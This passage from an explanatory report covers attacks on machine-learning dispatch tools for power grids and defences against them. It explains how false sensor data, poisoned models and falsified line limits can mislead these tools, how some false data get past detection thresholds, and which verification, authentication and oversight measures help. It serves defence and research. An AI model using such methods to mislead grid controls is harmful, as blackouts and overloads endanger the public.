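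An attacker inside a dispatch centre's network may also be able to open breakers or wipe computers, which takes less preparation than misleading a model and has a more certain effect. Misleading a model makes more sense for an attacker who cannot reach the controls, such as one with access only to a weather service or a supplier's update, or for one who wants to stay unnoticed.

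## Can a dispatch model be made robust, or proved so?

A grid company can reduce the harm an attack would do without knowing how likely the attack is. Before a model goes into service, its developers can train it on attacks, which usually makes its errors smaller but gives no guarantee. They can also verify the model by calculating the largest error it could make over a stated range of inputs. That limit holds for every input in the range, whether or not an attacker chose it.

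### Training on attacks

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the smallest average error on past examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average error when an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), \, y_i\big)$$

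Here $x_i$ is the true input, $y_i$ the right answer, $L$ the error and $\delta_i$ the attacker's change to the input, which can alter each reading by at most $\varepsilon$. Each round of training first searches for input changes that increase the current model's error, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that error.

Suppose two meters measure how far the same load is above or below normal, and a model estimates this deviation by adding 1.5 times the first reading to −0.5 times the second. When the load is 10 MW above normal, both meters read 10 and the model correctly gives 15 − 5 = 10. An attacker who can change each reading by 2 MW raises the first to 12 and lowers the second to 8, so the model gives 18 − 4 = 14, which is 4 MW too high. When the load is 10 MW below normal, the same attack changes the readings to −8 and −12, and the model gives −12 + 6 = −6, which is also 4 MW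 too high.

The training program now calculates how the squared error on these two altered examples depends on each weight. The average slopes are 16 and −16. The program subtracts 0.01 times each slope from the corresponding weight, which changes the weights to 1.34 and −0.34. The model is still exact on true readings, but the worst error has fallen from 4 to 3.36 MW. Further rounds can bring the worst error close to 2 MW, the best any weights can achieve with these meters.

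This model loses no accuracy because the meters duplicate each other. In other models, the input an attacker can exploit most may also be the most informative, so relying on it less makes ordinary predictions worse. With a neural network, the search for harmful changes is also only approximate, and training cannot protect against attacks the search misses.

### Topology controllers and line outages

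*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, by Pan, Lee and colleagues, reports an early test on dispatch tools. Their attacker disconnected lines, so the agent saw true readings of a damaged grid. They used a part of a 118-node test grid that had 36 substations and 59 lines. The attacker could cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, from only about a sixth of the lines.

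The full min-max problem would require training the agent and the attacker in turn. Earlier research had found this slow and no more effective, so Pan and colleagues trained an attacker first and then kept it fixed. The agent used the method that had won a 2020 contest. It trained for 100 rounds without an attacker and another 100 with one. For comparison, they trained other agents against random outages and against random outages that favoured heavily loaded lines. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a possible 864 (three days):

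| Attacker in training | No attack | Random | Random, loaded lines | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

In this experiment, the agent trained against the learned attacker did best in every test, including those with weaker attackers it had not met before. Its ordinary performance improved too, perhaps because the attacker's outages forced it to practise on a strained grid. Agents trained on random outages gained nothing against the learned attacker.

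Even the best agent lasted only about 28 hours on average under the learned attack. A determined opponent with a simulator would train a new attacker against the improved agent, but Pan and colleagues do not report doing this. Some later researchers train the attacker and the agent together. Wu and colleagues describe a voltage-control study in which the attacker and the controller have opposite rewards, so each has to adapt as the other improves.

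### Voltage control and false readings

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, by Chung and Zhang, applies adversarial training to a voltage controller that may receive false readings. The controller trained for 9,000 simulated days on a 123-node distribution network. It used only true data for the first 1,000 days, because strong attacks early in training can prevent it from learning the basic task. After that, each training update had a 50% chance of using falsified voltage readings, with errors of up to 0.1 per unit.

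One version trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method and another on projected gradient descent with 20 steps. The tests covered 50 simulated days. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

| Attack in training | Reward, no attack | Reward, one-step attack | Reward, 20-step attack | Voltage violations, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
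| One-step | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 257 |
| 20-step | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 |

Neither form of adversarial training reduced the ordinary reward. However, the controller trained without attacks was a weak baseline, with 650 voltage violations in the 1,200 test hours even when every reading was accurate. Adversarial training might have reduced the reward of a better-trained controller. The results do show one drawback, more frequent switching, which wears out voltage regulators and capacitor switches. Under the one-step attack, the controller trained on the 20-step attack operated its equipment 8.7 times an hour, compared with 6.2 under the attack it had trained on.

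Chung and Zhang describe their controller as robust in previously unseen attack scenarios. But the one-step attack is a simpler version of the 20-step attack, with the same target and the same limit on how much each reading can be changed. The test does not show how the controller would cope with a few much larger errors, false battery data or a learned attacker that waits for the right moment.

### Calculating the worst case

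A search that finds no harmful input proves little, since a better search might find one. This doubt applies wherever Parker's searches failed to converge. Verification has to account for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs.

This is possible because many neural networks are made of simple pieces. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$: it passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose a tiny OPF proxy has one such unit and sets a generator's output in megawatts according to the demand $d$:

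$$g(d) = 40 + \max(0, \; 1.5d - 90)$$

Demand can range from 50 to 120 MW, and the generator's limit is 120 MW. The developers test the proxy at demands up to 110 MW. The highest output they see is 115 MW, so they find no violation. But at a demand of 120 MW, the proxy schedules 130 MW, which is 10 MW over the limit.

To find this without trying every load, a verifier describes the unit with a binary variable $b$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The unit's input $z = 1.5d - 90$ lies between −15 and 90, and its output $y$ must satisfy

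$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le 90b, \qquad y \le z + 15(1 - b)$$

With $b = 0$, these conditions force $y$ to be zero and allow only loads up to 60 MW, so the generator's output is 40 MW. With $b = 1$, they force $y$ to equal $z$ and allow only loads of 60 MW or more, where output is highest at $d = 120$. The two cases cover every permitted load, so the verifier has proved that output never exceeds 130 MW. It has also found the load that causes the worst violation.

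A network with 150 units has $2^{150}$ combinations of on and off, but a solver does not have to check them all. If it can show that no combination with a certain unit switched off could produce a worse violation than the worst already found, it discards half the combinations at once. Solving time still grows quickly with the number of units.

### Sampled and proved violations

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used this method on OPF proxies for the simplified DC model. Each proxy had three layers of 50 ReLU units. The researchers let every load vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum, solved 100,000 random cases for each of seven test grids, and trained five networks per grid. They then compared the worst violation in all those cases with the proved worst case. These are some of the averages, in megawatts:

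| Grid | Generator limits, sampled | Generator limits, proved | Line limits, sampled | Line limits, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 nodes | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 nodes | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 nodes | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

According to the abstract, the proved worst cases are up to ten times the sampled ones. In the full results, the average ratio is 6.7 and the largest is 32.7, for the lines of the 118-node grid. Verification can also be reassuring. For the 57-node grid, it proves that no permitted load pattern would overload a line.

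The largest generator violations often occurred at the one generator whose output the network does not predict. That generator makes up the difference between demand and the others' total output, so errors in their predicted outputs can add up there.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range, where random samples rarely fall. If a violation requires ten particular loads to be in the top tenth of their ranges at once, a random sample has a one in ten billion chance of showing it. On three of the grids, every worst case shrank by more than 80 per cent when the same networks were checked only for loads between 68 and 92 per cent of the maximum. Developers can therefore reduce the worst cases by training a proxy on a wider range of loads than the grid company will use it for.

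Tightening the bounds and finding the worst violations took about five minutes per network on a laptop. Finding the largest possible gap in cost took longer, because the verifier also has to represent the true optimum. Calculating the largest differences in cost and generator output took 26 minutes for the 118-node grid and did not finish within three hours for the two largest grids.

Venzke and colleagues weakened the guarantee by treating 56 per cent of the units as permanently on or off because they had behaved that way in all the sampled cases. The guarantee therefore does not cover any input that would switch one of those units. In the toy proxy, if every sampled load had been below 60 MW, the same assumption would have fixed the unit as off and given a worst case of 40 MW instead of 130 MW. A verifier can avoid this by fixing only units it has proved cannot switch.

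### Using the bounds in training

The full AC model is harder to verify because its equations multiply voltages and currents together. Giraud and colleagues therefore used a faster method called CROWN, which encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines. For the toy unit, a line rising from 0 at $z = -15$ to 90 at $z = 90$ is never below the true output. At a demand of 60 MW, the unit outputs 0 but the line gives 12.9, so the bound is valid but loose. In a large neural network, this gap can grow from layer to layer.

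The method is fast enough to run during training. Giraud and colleagues calculated an upper bound on each worst-case violation and added the average of these bounds to the quantity that training minimises. The network trained without the bounds for the first 50 passes through the data, then with bounds on voltage and line-current violations, and after pass 300 with bounds on generator violations too.

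The table shows the results for the design that predicts the voltage at every node. Each pair gives the proved bound on the worst violation, in per unit, first after ordinary training and then after training with bounds. For generator output, one unit is 100 MW on the customary base.

| Grid | Units per layer | Generator output | Line current | Voltage | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
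| 57 nodes | 100 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| 118 nodes | 100 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| 300 nodes | 150 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.9 → 8.0 |
| 793 nodes | 250 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 19.9 → 28.3 |

The enormous reductions partly reflect how the bounds were calculated. A bound of 3,820 corresponds to 382,000 MW, on a grid with about 13,000 MW of total demand, so it mainly shows how loose the bound was. The researchers also stopped each search after 100 seconds on the smaller grids and 300 on the larger ones. In the test cases, the largest violation of generator limits hardly changed on the two larger grids and grew on the two smaller ones. Training with bounds clearly made the networks easier to verify, but there is less evidence that it made them behave better.

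The remaining bounds are too large for a grid company to rely on. At 793 nodes, the proof shows only that no voltage will be more than 0.35 per unit outside its limits, and the permitted band is usually about 0.1 per unit wide. The true worst case lies between the 0.05 seen in testing and 0.35. Generator violations matter less because software can hold each generator within its limits, although other generators then have to make up the difference.

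The effect on ordinary performance was mixed. Average cost optimality fell by two percentage points on the 300-node grid and rose slightly on the largest one. But the predicted voltages also have to deliver the right power to each node, and on the 793-node grid the average match at individual loads fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent. The verified limits do not include this balance, so a network could be proved to keep line currents within limits and still deliver too little power.

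The generator-setting design avoids that problem by using a conventional power-flow calculation. But CROWN cannot be applied to an iterative solver, so the researchers could not prove anything about that design's line currents. A grid company currently has to choose between a proxy that guarantees the power balance and one whose line currents it can verify.

### Other kinds of guarantee

A lower bound shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the calculated value, which can give a grid company reason to reject a model but can't prove the model safe. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) calculates such a bound for neural networks that choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk. In the calculation, an attacker chooses the demand and the fire risk of each line, the neural network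 switches lines, and the grid company then adjusts its generators to disconnect as few customers as possible. The bound always exceeded the worst case found by random sampling, on grids of up to 118 nodes and with networks of up to nearly 10 million parameters.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) argues that worst-case verification is too pessimistic a test for adopting a proxy, because even good proxies do very badly on some rare inputs. It proposes certifying each answer separately and using a conventional solver when the certificate is not good enough. The objection is fair for rare failures in ordinary use, but an attacker may look for exactly those inputs and could force the grid company back to the slow solver when time is short.

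Such certificates are possible because every dispatch problem has a companion problem that gives a lower limit on cost. In the city example, the cost would be €6,000 an hour if generator B supplied everything. Each megawatt from generator A saves €30, and A can securely send at most 80 MW, so no secure dispatch can cost less than €3,600. If a proxy's dispatch is secure and costs €3,630, it must be within 1 per cent of the lowest possible cost.

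### Dispatch that withstands outages

The min-max idea also works without a neural network. Donti, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, treat the dispatch itself as the thing to train and equipment outages as the attack:

$$\min_{x} \; \max_{y} \; \ell(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le y_j \le 1, \quad \sum_j y_j \le k$$

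Here $x$ is the dispatch, $\ell$ combines its cost with any failure to meet the grid's equations, and $y_j$ is how far line or generator $j$ is out of service. Allowing partial outages means the search can use gradients instead of testing every combination.

In the city example, the attacker responds to the cheapest dispatch by removing one of the two circuits, which overloads the other. The next step shifts some production to B, and repeating this process leads to the secure dispatch. If the attacker could remove both circuits, B would have to supply the whole city.

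Donti and colleagues applied the method to a grid with 4,622 nodes and 6,133 possible outages, which can combine in more than 38 billion ways if three happen at once. The calculation took 21 minutes on a laptop, since the work per step does not depend on the number of simultaneous outages. They then checked samples of the outages with a commercial power-flow program and counted violations:

| Simultaneous outages | Cases tested | Ordinary OPF | Conventional N−1 program | Min-max method |
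|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
| Two | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
| Three | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

The improvement is clearest for three simultaneous outages, but it has not been proved. The tests covered about one in 90,000 of the possible triple outages, and 191 of the violations did not occur under the ordinary dispatch. Some violations are unavoidable because certain combinations of outages cut off part of the grid.

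More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to produce secure dispatches directly. *Loop-OPF* (2026) reports one that met every limit in all 2,000 test cases on a 300-node grid, including after any of 32 line outages. Two earlier methods needed a repair step. Without it, their worst overloads after an outage averaged 18.4 and 12.7 MW. Zero failures in 2,000 random cases suggests a failure rate below about 0.15 per cent for similar demand patterns. That estimate does not apply to demand patterns chosen by an attacker, or to outages of lines other than the 32 tested, which were those carrying the most power.

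### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the range of inputs the verifier considered. The toy proxy never schedules more than 130 MW for loads up to 120 MW, but at 130 MW of demand it would schedule 145. Venzke and colleagues left out loads above their usual maximum because the OPF problem often has no solution there, yet that is when an operator most needs reliable advice. Liu, He and colleagues tested proxies under heavy demand and found that performance can deteriorate badly outside the training range. A grid company can at least check whether each input lies within the verified range and use a conventional solver when it doesn't.

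False data inside the range are harder to deal with. Suppose a verifier has proved that a proxy gives a secure dispatch for any demand the city might report, up to 120 MW. True demand is 120 MW, but an attacker makes it appear to be 100 MW. The proxy schedules 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B, which is right for 100 MW. If A then makes up the missing 20 MW, the loss of one circuit would overload the other, despite the proof.

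A verifier can cover some of this risk by treating true and reported demand as separate unknowns that differ by no more than a set limit. The proof then holds for any false data within that limit. But an attacker who keeps the readings consistent with one another can get much larger changes past bad-data detection, so it isn't obvious what limit the grid company should choose.

The proof also relies on the verifier's model of the grid. If the model gives the circuits to the city a limit of 80 MW, but hot weather has reduced the real limit to 70 MW, a dispatch can satisfy the proof and still overload them. Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, have begun to allow for such errors. Their method follows a set of possible inputs, including bounded errors in the electrical properties of the lines,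 through a graph neural network. They tested it on grids of up to 118 nodes.

Giraud and colleagues' method still assumes that the grid company knows which lines are connected. If a line goes out for maintenance or an operator splits a busbar, the earlier proof no longer applies. Even a few substations allow too many layouts to verify them all in advance. They also leave limits on how fast generators can change their output for future work. Even a complete proof for each moment would therefore not show that the generators could follow the schedule from one moment to the next.

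## How can a control centre limit the harm of a misled model?

Adversarial training and verification cannot protect a model from false data that look plausible. A grid company therefore also needs safeguards outside the model to check its input data, check its recommendations, and limit how far a wrong recommendation can change the dispatch.

### One recommendation with five possible causes

In the first section's example, a city needs 120 MW. The secure dispatch draws 80 MW from generator A, over two circuits that can carry 80 MW each, and 40 MW from generator B inside the city. Suppose a dispatch tool recommends lowering B to 20 MW. A would then have to supply 100 MW, and losing one circuit would overload the other by 20 MW.

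Five attacks could lead to this recommendation. An attacker on a communication link could have changed the city's demand reading from 120 to 100 MW, or compromised meters could have sent 100 MW. A weather provider's compromised server could have supplied false temperatures that lowered the demand forecast to 100 MW. Someone could have raised the recorded limit of each circuit to 100 MW. Or an attacker could have poisoned the model itself, with every input correct.

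### Checking the data

Authentication lets the dispatch centre reject altered messages. The substation and the dispatch centre share a secret key. The substation calculates a short code from the key, the reading and the time, and sends it with the reading. The dispatch centre repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. An attacker who changes a reading from 120 to 100 without the key has to guess the new code, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit code correctly is one in $2^{128}$.

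Authentication does nothing against the other four attacks. False readings from a compromised meter pass authentication, as described in the second section, and so do false temperatures from the weather provider's own server.

A grid company can protect state estimation without securing every meter. As the second section explained, an attacker who adds $a = Hc$ to the readings passes bad-data detection. If the company secures some meters so well that nobody can falsify them, the attack has to leave those readings unchanged:

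$$H_P \, c = 0$$

where $H_P$ contains the rows of $H$ for the protected meters. If the protected readings are enough to determine every unknown, the only solution is $c = 0$, which is no attack at all. At the junction with three meters and two unknowns, protecting any two meters is enough. On the 300-node grid with 1,122 meters, the company would have to protect about 300. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, point out that such upgrades are expensive.

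The company can also compare the reading of 100 MW with a second source, such as separate meters inside the city, and the forecast with another weather provider's. If the second source gives 120 MW, the difference exposes the false data. But even without an attack, two sources never agree exactly. If each is typically off by 2 MW, they typically differ by $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} = 2.8$ MW. An alarm set at three times that, about 8.5 MW, would rarely go off by mistake, but an attacker could introduce an error of 8 MW without triggering it. In the third section's example, an error of only 5 MW removed a 500 MW unit from the schedule.

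CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, advises companies to train staff to check an AI system's output against readings from other sensors, such as separate voltage measurements, and to know what to do when the two disagree.

### Why a check needs its own evidence

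A conventional power-flow calculation can test the recommendation before anyone carries it out. If the model is poisoned but the data are correct, the calculation uses a demand of 120 MW and a limit of 80 MW per circuit. It shows that losing a circuit would cause a 20 MW overload, so the company rejects the recommendation.

If the demand data are false, the same calculation uses a demand of 100 MW. With 20 MW from B, only 80 MW has to come from A, so the dispatch looks secure. If someone has raised the recorded limit, the calculation puts 100 MW on the remaining circuit but compares it with a limit of 100 MW. In both cases a sound calculation approves the wrong dispatch because it uses the same false data as the tool. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) makes the general point that a check provides no independent assurance if it relies on the same evidence as the tool.

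Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of compromising any particular data source. If the check and the tool read separate sources, the attacker has to compromise both, and the chance of success falls to one in a hundred, provided the two are independent. If they read the same source, the chance stays at one in ten, however many checks read that source.

Sources that look separate may be open to the same attack. Two meters may send their readings through one gateway, and one stolen password may open accounts with two weather providers. A company that wants independent evidence has to trace each source's data to their origin and find out who can change them on the way.

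The independent source can be imprecise and cover only part of the grid. Here it only has to show whether the city is using roughly 100 or 120 MW, and a telephone call to the city's distribution company could establish that. If the power-flow check then uses 120 MW as the demand, it finds the overload whether the false data came from the link, the meters or the weather provider.

### Limits, approval and fallback

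A control centre can limit how far the tool may move a set-point, which is the output a generator is told to produce. This works against all five attacks because it doesn't depend on knowing whether the recommendation is right. Suppose the tool may move each generator by at most 5 MW every 15 minutes. Its first step lowers B only to 35 MW, so the loss of a circuit would overload the other by 5 MW instead of 20. But the fourth step, 45 minutes after the first, still lowers B to 20 MW. The company can prevent this by also limiting total movement, for instance to 10 MW until someone has checked the demand against an independent source.

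Such limits are less useful for decisions that the company cannot divide into steps, such as whether to open a coupler or, if a false forecast misleads unit commitment, whether to leave B off for the day. Tight limits can also delay a correct response in an emergency, so they should restrict the tool but not the operator.

The operator may notice that the recommendation makes no sense and stop it, since city demand does not normally fall by 20 MW just before the evening peak. But if the display shows the same false demand reading, a fall to 100 MW looks real, and a false forecast of mild weather would seem to explain it. Time also limits how carefully an operator can check, because a tool that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 288 a day. CISA is particularly cautious about AI systems that act on equipment directly, because problems can grow before the operator notices them.

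If the operator rejects the recommendation, the company still needs a dispatch. A conventional solver with the correct data would keep A at 80 MW and B at 40, which deals with a poisoned model. With a false demand of 100 MW, however, the solver would also lower B to 20 MW. Switching off the AI does not remove the false data, so the company has to change the data source too:

| Cause of the recommendation | Authentication | Independent demand data | Power-flow check on the tool's data | Conventional solver on the tool's data |
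|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered message | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compromised meters | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| False weather data | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Raised circuit limit | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Poisoned model | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it |

All four safeguards miss the raised circuit limit. To catch it, the company has to compare the limits in its grid model with a separate record, such as the ratings from the engineers who maintain the line.

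Until the company knows which data are right, it can hold the last dispatch that passed an independent check. With B held at 40 MW, that dispatch stays secure if demand is really 120 MW. If demand has fallen to 100 MW, A drops to 60 MW and supply costs €3,200 an hour instead of €2,600. The company would spend the extra €600 an hour to avoid acting on a false reading, which would leave the city one fault away from an overload.

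CISA recommends that companies decide in advance when to stop using an AI system, for example when its output falls below a set standard of performance or safety. They should then be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. CISA also recommends including the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in incident plans. For a dispatch tool, this means maintaining the conventional solver and keeping it fast enough to take over, since an attacker could try to trigger the fallback at a busy moment.

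### Changing the grid to expose false readings

Other defences aim to detect false readings before they reach the dispatch tool. The second section described false data that pass both the residual test and a neural network trained to recognise attacks. To design such data, an attacker must know the grid and, in the strongest version of the attack, the neural network. A moving target defence changes both from time to time, so the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

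Chen and colleagues replace the single trained neural network with ten modified copies. They randomly change each weight by up to 10 per cent, then retrain each copy on false data of a different typical size. Some copies also receive adversarial training. A majority vote among the copies determines whether the readings are classified as false. An attack designed to fool the original network is less likely to fool most of the copies.

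A control centre can also change the grid itself. Devices attached to some power lines can adjust their reactance, the property that largely determines how power divides between parallel routes. Suppose two lines connect the same two nodes and each carries 10 MW for every degree of difference in voltage angle, so $H = (10, 10)^T$. At a difference of 5 degrees, both meters read 50 MW. If an attacker adds 40 MW to each reading, the difference appears to be 9 degrees and the residual is zero.

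The company then raises the second line's reactance by a quarter, so that it carries only 8 MW per degree and $H' = (10, 8)^T$. At 5 degrees the true readings are now 50 and 40 MW. If the attacker again adds 40 MW to each, the meters show 90 and 80 MW. The best fit is 9.4 degrees, which would give 94 and 75 MW. The residual has a length of 6.2, above the threshold of 4 used in earlier examples, and the test flags the readings. In general, the old attack adds

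$$(I - H'K')\,Hc$$

to the residual, where $K'$ is the estimation matrix for the new grid. This is zero only if the old false vector also happens to fit the new grid.

A smaller attack could still get through. Adding 20 MW to each reading gives a residual of only 3.1. The company could catch it by changing the reactance more, but this would push power further from its cheapest routes. Chen and colleagues measure the size of the change by the smallest angle between the old and new sets of undetectable attacks, which is 0.11 radians in the two-line example. On a 14-node test grid with adjustable devices on seven lines, they found:

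| Defence | Angle | Attacks detected | Time to prepare | Extra generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, six with adversarial training | none | 94.2% | 64 minutes | 0 |
| Grid change and residual test | 0.4 | over 99% | none | 1.6% |
| Grid change and one retrained network | 0.4 | over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Grid change and ten networks | 0.35 | over 99% | 18 minutes | 0.96% |
| Grid change and ten networks, one with adversarial training | 0.15 | over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

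For a company that spends €1 billion a year on generation, the second row amounts to €16 million a year and the last row to €1 million. At an angle of 0.15, the grid change and residual test alone would have detected only 9 per cent of attacks on the 14-node grid, 2 per cent on the 30-node grid and 5 per cent on the 118-node grid. Together with the ten networks, they detected over 99 per cent on all three. The company can train the next set of networks while the current one is in use, so preparation time is not a serious obstacle. Earlier research that Chen and colleagues cite suggests changing the reactances every few hours.

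The percentages apply to an attacker who knows the old grid settings and the original network but not their replacements. An intruder in the dispatch centre's own systems might be able to read the new settings as soon as they take effect. The cost figures exclude the price of the devices, on the assumption that the company already has them. The method also shows that some readings are false without identifying which, so the operator would still have to find out which meters to distrust.

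Chen and colleagues report over 99 per cent accuracy on a mixture of genuine readings and ordinary false data, but give no separate rate of false alarms. If half the mixture was genuine, up to 2 per cent of genuine readings could still have triggered false alarms. With one state estimate every five minutes, that rate would produce almost six false alarms a day.

### False readings that are too smooth

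An attacker without a model of the grid can train a neural network on old SCADA readings to generate false ones. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), a preprint submitted to the IEEE, reports that such readings tend to fit the grid's equations suspiciously well.

The reason is that real measurements contain random noise, which a neural network cannot predict. Suppose a meter reads 98, 101, 99 and 102 MW on four occasions when the true flow is 100 MW. A network trained to minimise the squared error does best by predicting the average, 100 MW. Its false readings therefore contain less noise than real ones. State estimation reveals this by removing most of the variation caused by real changes in the grid, which leaves the residual. As in the seventh section, the company can divide each meter's residual by its normal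 error, square the results and add them up.

With genuine readings, this total, called $J$, averages about 41 on the 14-node test grid, which is the number of readings (68) minus the number of unknowns (27). Bad-data detection flags $J$ only when it is too large, here above 56.9, so it does not flag a value of 2.

Liu and colleagues add a lower threshold. They calculate $J$ for 1,200 sets of genuine readings and flag any new value outside the middle 95 per cent, which on the 14-node grid runs from about 25 to 60. They tested this on three kinds of generated attack, using demand patterns from Texas:

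| Grid | Median $J$, genuine readings | Median $J$, attacks | Detected by ordinary test | Detected with both thresholds | False alarms with both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 40.2 | 1.9 to 10.0 | 1 to 5% | 89 to 93% | 4.0% |
| 118 nodes | 354.7 | 8.0 to 16.0 | 2 to 5% | 99% | 4.1% |

The extra test takes less than a millionth of a second, compared with 45 thousandths of a second for state estimation on the larger grid, and needs no examples of attacks. Neural networks trained on classical false data injection failed to recognise any of the generated attacks. Three standard anomaly detectors caught at most 6 per cent, because they flag readings far from the normal ones and the attack readings were unusually close to the centre of the normal range.

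Detection was weaker when the meters' noise did not follow a bell curve or was correlated between meters, as it may be on a real grid. In trials of one of the three attacks on the 14-node grid, the test then caught 70 to 88 per cent of false readings, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3 to 6.4 per cent. A classifier trained on 100 labelled examples each of genuine and false readings caught about 99 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was higher, at 6 to 10 per cent.

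Liu and colleagues also examined whether an attacker could stop training the generator early, while its readings were still irregular enough to look normal. At the worst point for the defender, the two thresholds caught only 61 per cent of one attack, but many of the false readings were then irregular enough to fail the ordinary test. Whenever the ordinary test caught 6 per cent or less, the two thresholds together caught at least 73 per cent. The study did not cover attackers who know about the lower threshold and adapt to it.

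The test also cannot detect classical false data injection, because adding $Hc$ leaves the residual, and so $J$, unchanged. A moving target defence is better suited to that attack. The attacker in this study replaces readings on their way from the substations to the dispatch centre, so authenticating the messages would also stop the attack, unless the attacker had the keys.

With 288 state estimates a day, a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent means about 12 false alarms daily, or 4,200 a year. If one real attack a year affected 12 consecutive estimates and the test caught 90 per cent of them, only about one alarm in 390 would be genuine. CISA advises companies to compare false alarms with real events in this way before relying on an AI system's results. The company could reduce false alarms by ignoring alarms until three occur in a row. If the false alarms were independent, three in a row would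 occur by chance about once every eight weeks, while an attack that lasted an hour would still almost certainly trigger them. Waiting for the third alarm would delay the warning by at least ten minutes.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For a dispatch tool, these powers are most useful when the operator also has independent data showing that a recommendation is wrong.

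The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a summary page without legal force, the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. As the first section showed, average accuracy is a poor guide to performance under attack. The Act separately requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. It also allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup plans, and a conventional solver kept ready for use could count as one.

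The article leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. It sets no minimum detection rate or maximum acceptable error, and leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to be developed later. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. compared these provisions with machine learning research and found shortcomings that they hope future standards will address.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028.

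Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, but it isn't obvious which dispatch tools that includes. A model that automatically disconnects load to prevent a blackout seems a much clearer case than a demand-forecasting model whose results an engineer reviews the day before. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission issued draft guidelines in 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. A grid company that develops a high-risk tool for its own use counts as the tool's provider, so it cannot leave these duties to a supplier.

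In the United States, NERC's reliability standards are already binding, and companies that break them can face fines. The standards cover data, software and control systems, not machine learning specifically. CIP-012 requires companies to protect real-time data from unauthorised changes as it travels between control centres. It does not cover the links from substations, where the attacker in the city example altered the demand reading. TOP-010 requires a procedure for handling poor-quality real-time data, and CIP-013-2, described in the second section, covers suppliers. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in system operations is not a standard and creates no duties.

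CISA's joint guidance is also voluntary, but it covers AI in much more detail. It advises companies to limit how far AI may control equipment without a person in the loop, and says language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial systems. Under this advice, an AI assistant in the control room could summarise alarms, but it should not decide by itself whether the grid can survive the loss of a line.

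Where an AI system runs outside the control network, CISA prefers the network to send data out to it, so that the AI has no permanent route in. This would make it harder for someone who had compromised a cloud forecasting service to reach the dispatch centre through it. CISA also advises that contracts require suppliers to explain what AI their products contain and to report any sign that it can give improper advice, and that the grid company be able to switch AI features off.

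CISA also advises companies to log an AI system's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity that distinguishes the AI from people and other machines. The accounts of the attacks in Ukraine and Poland lack these records. The company would have to store the logs where an intruder in the dispatch centre could not alter them.

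## How far should operators trust these tools?

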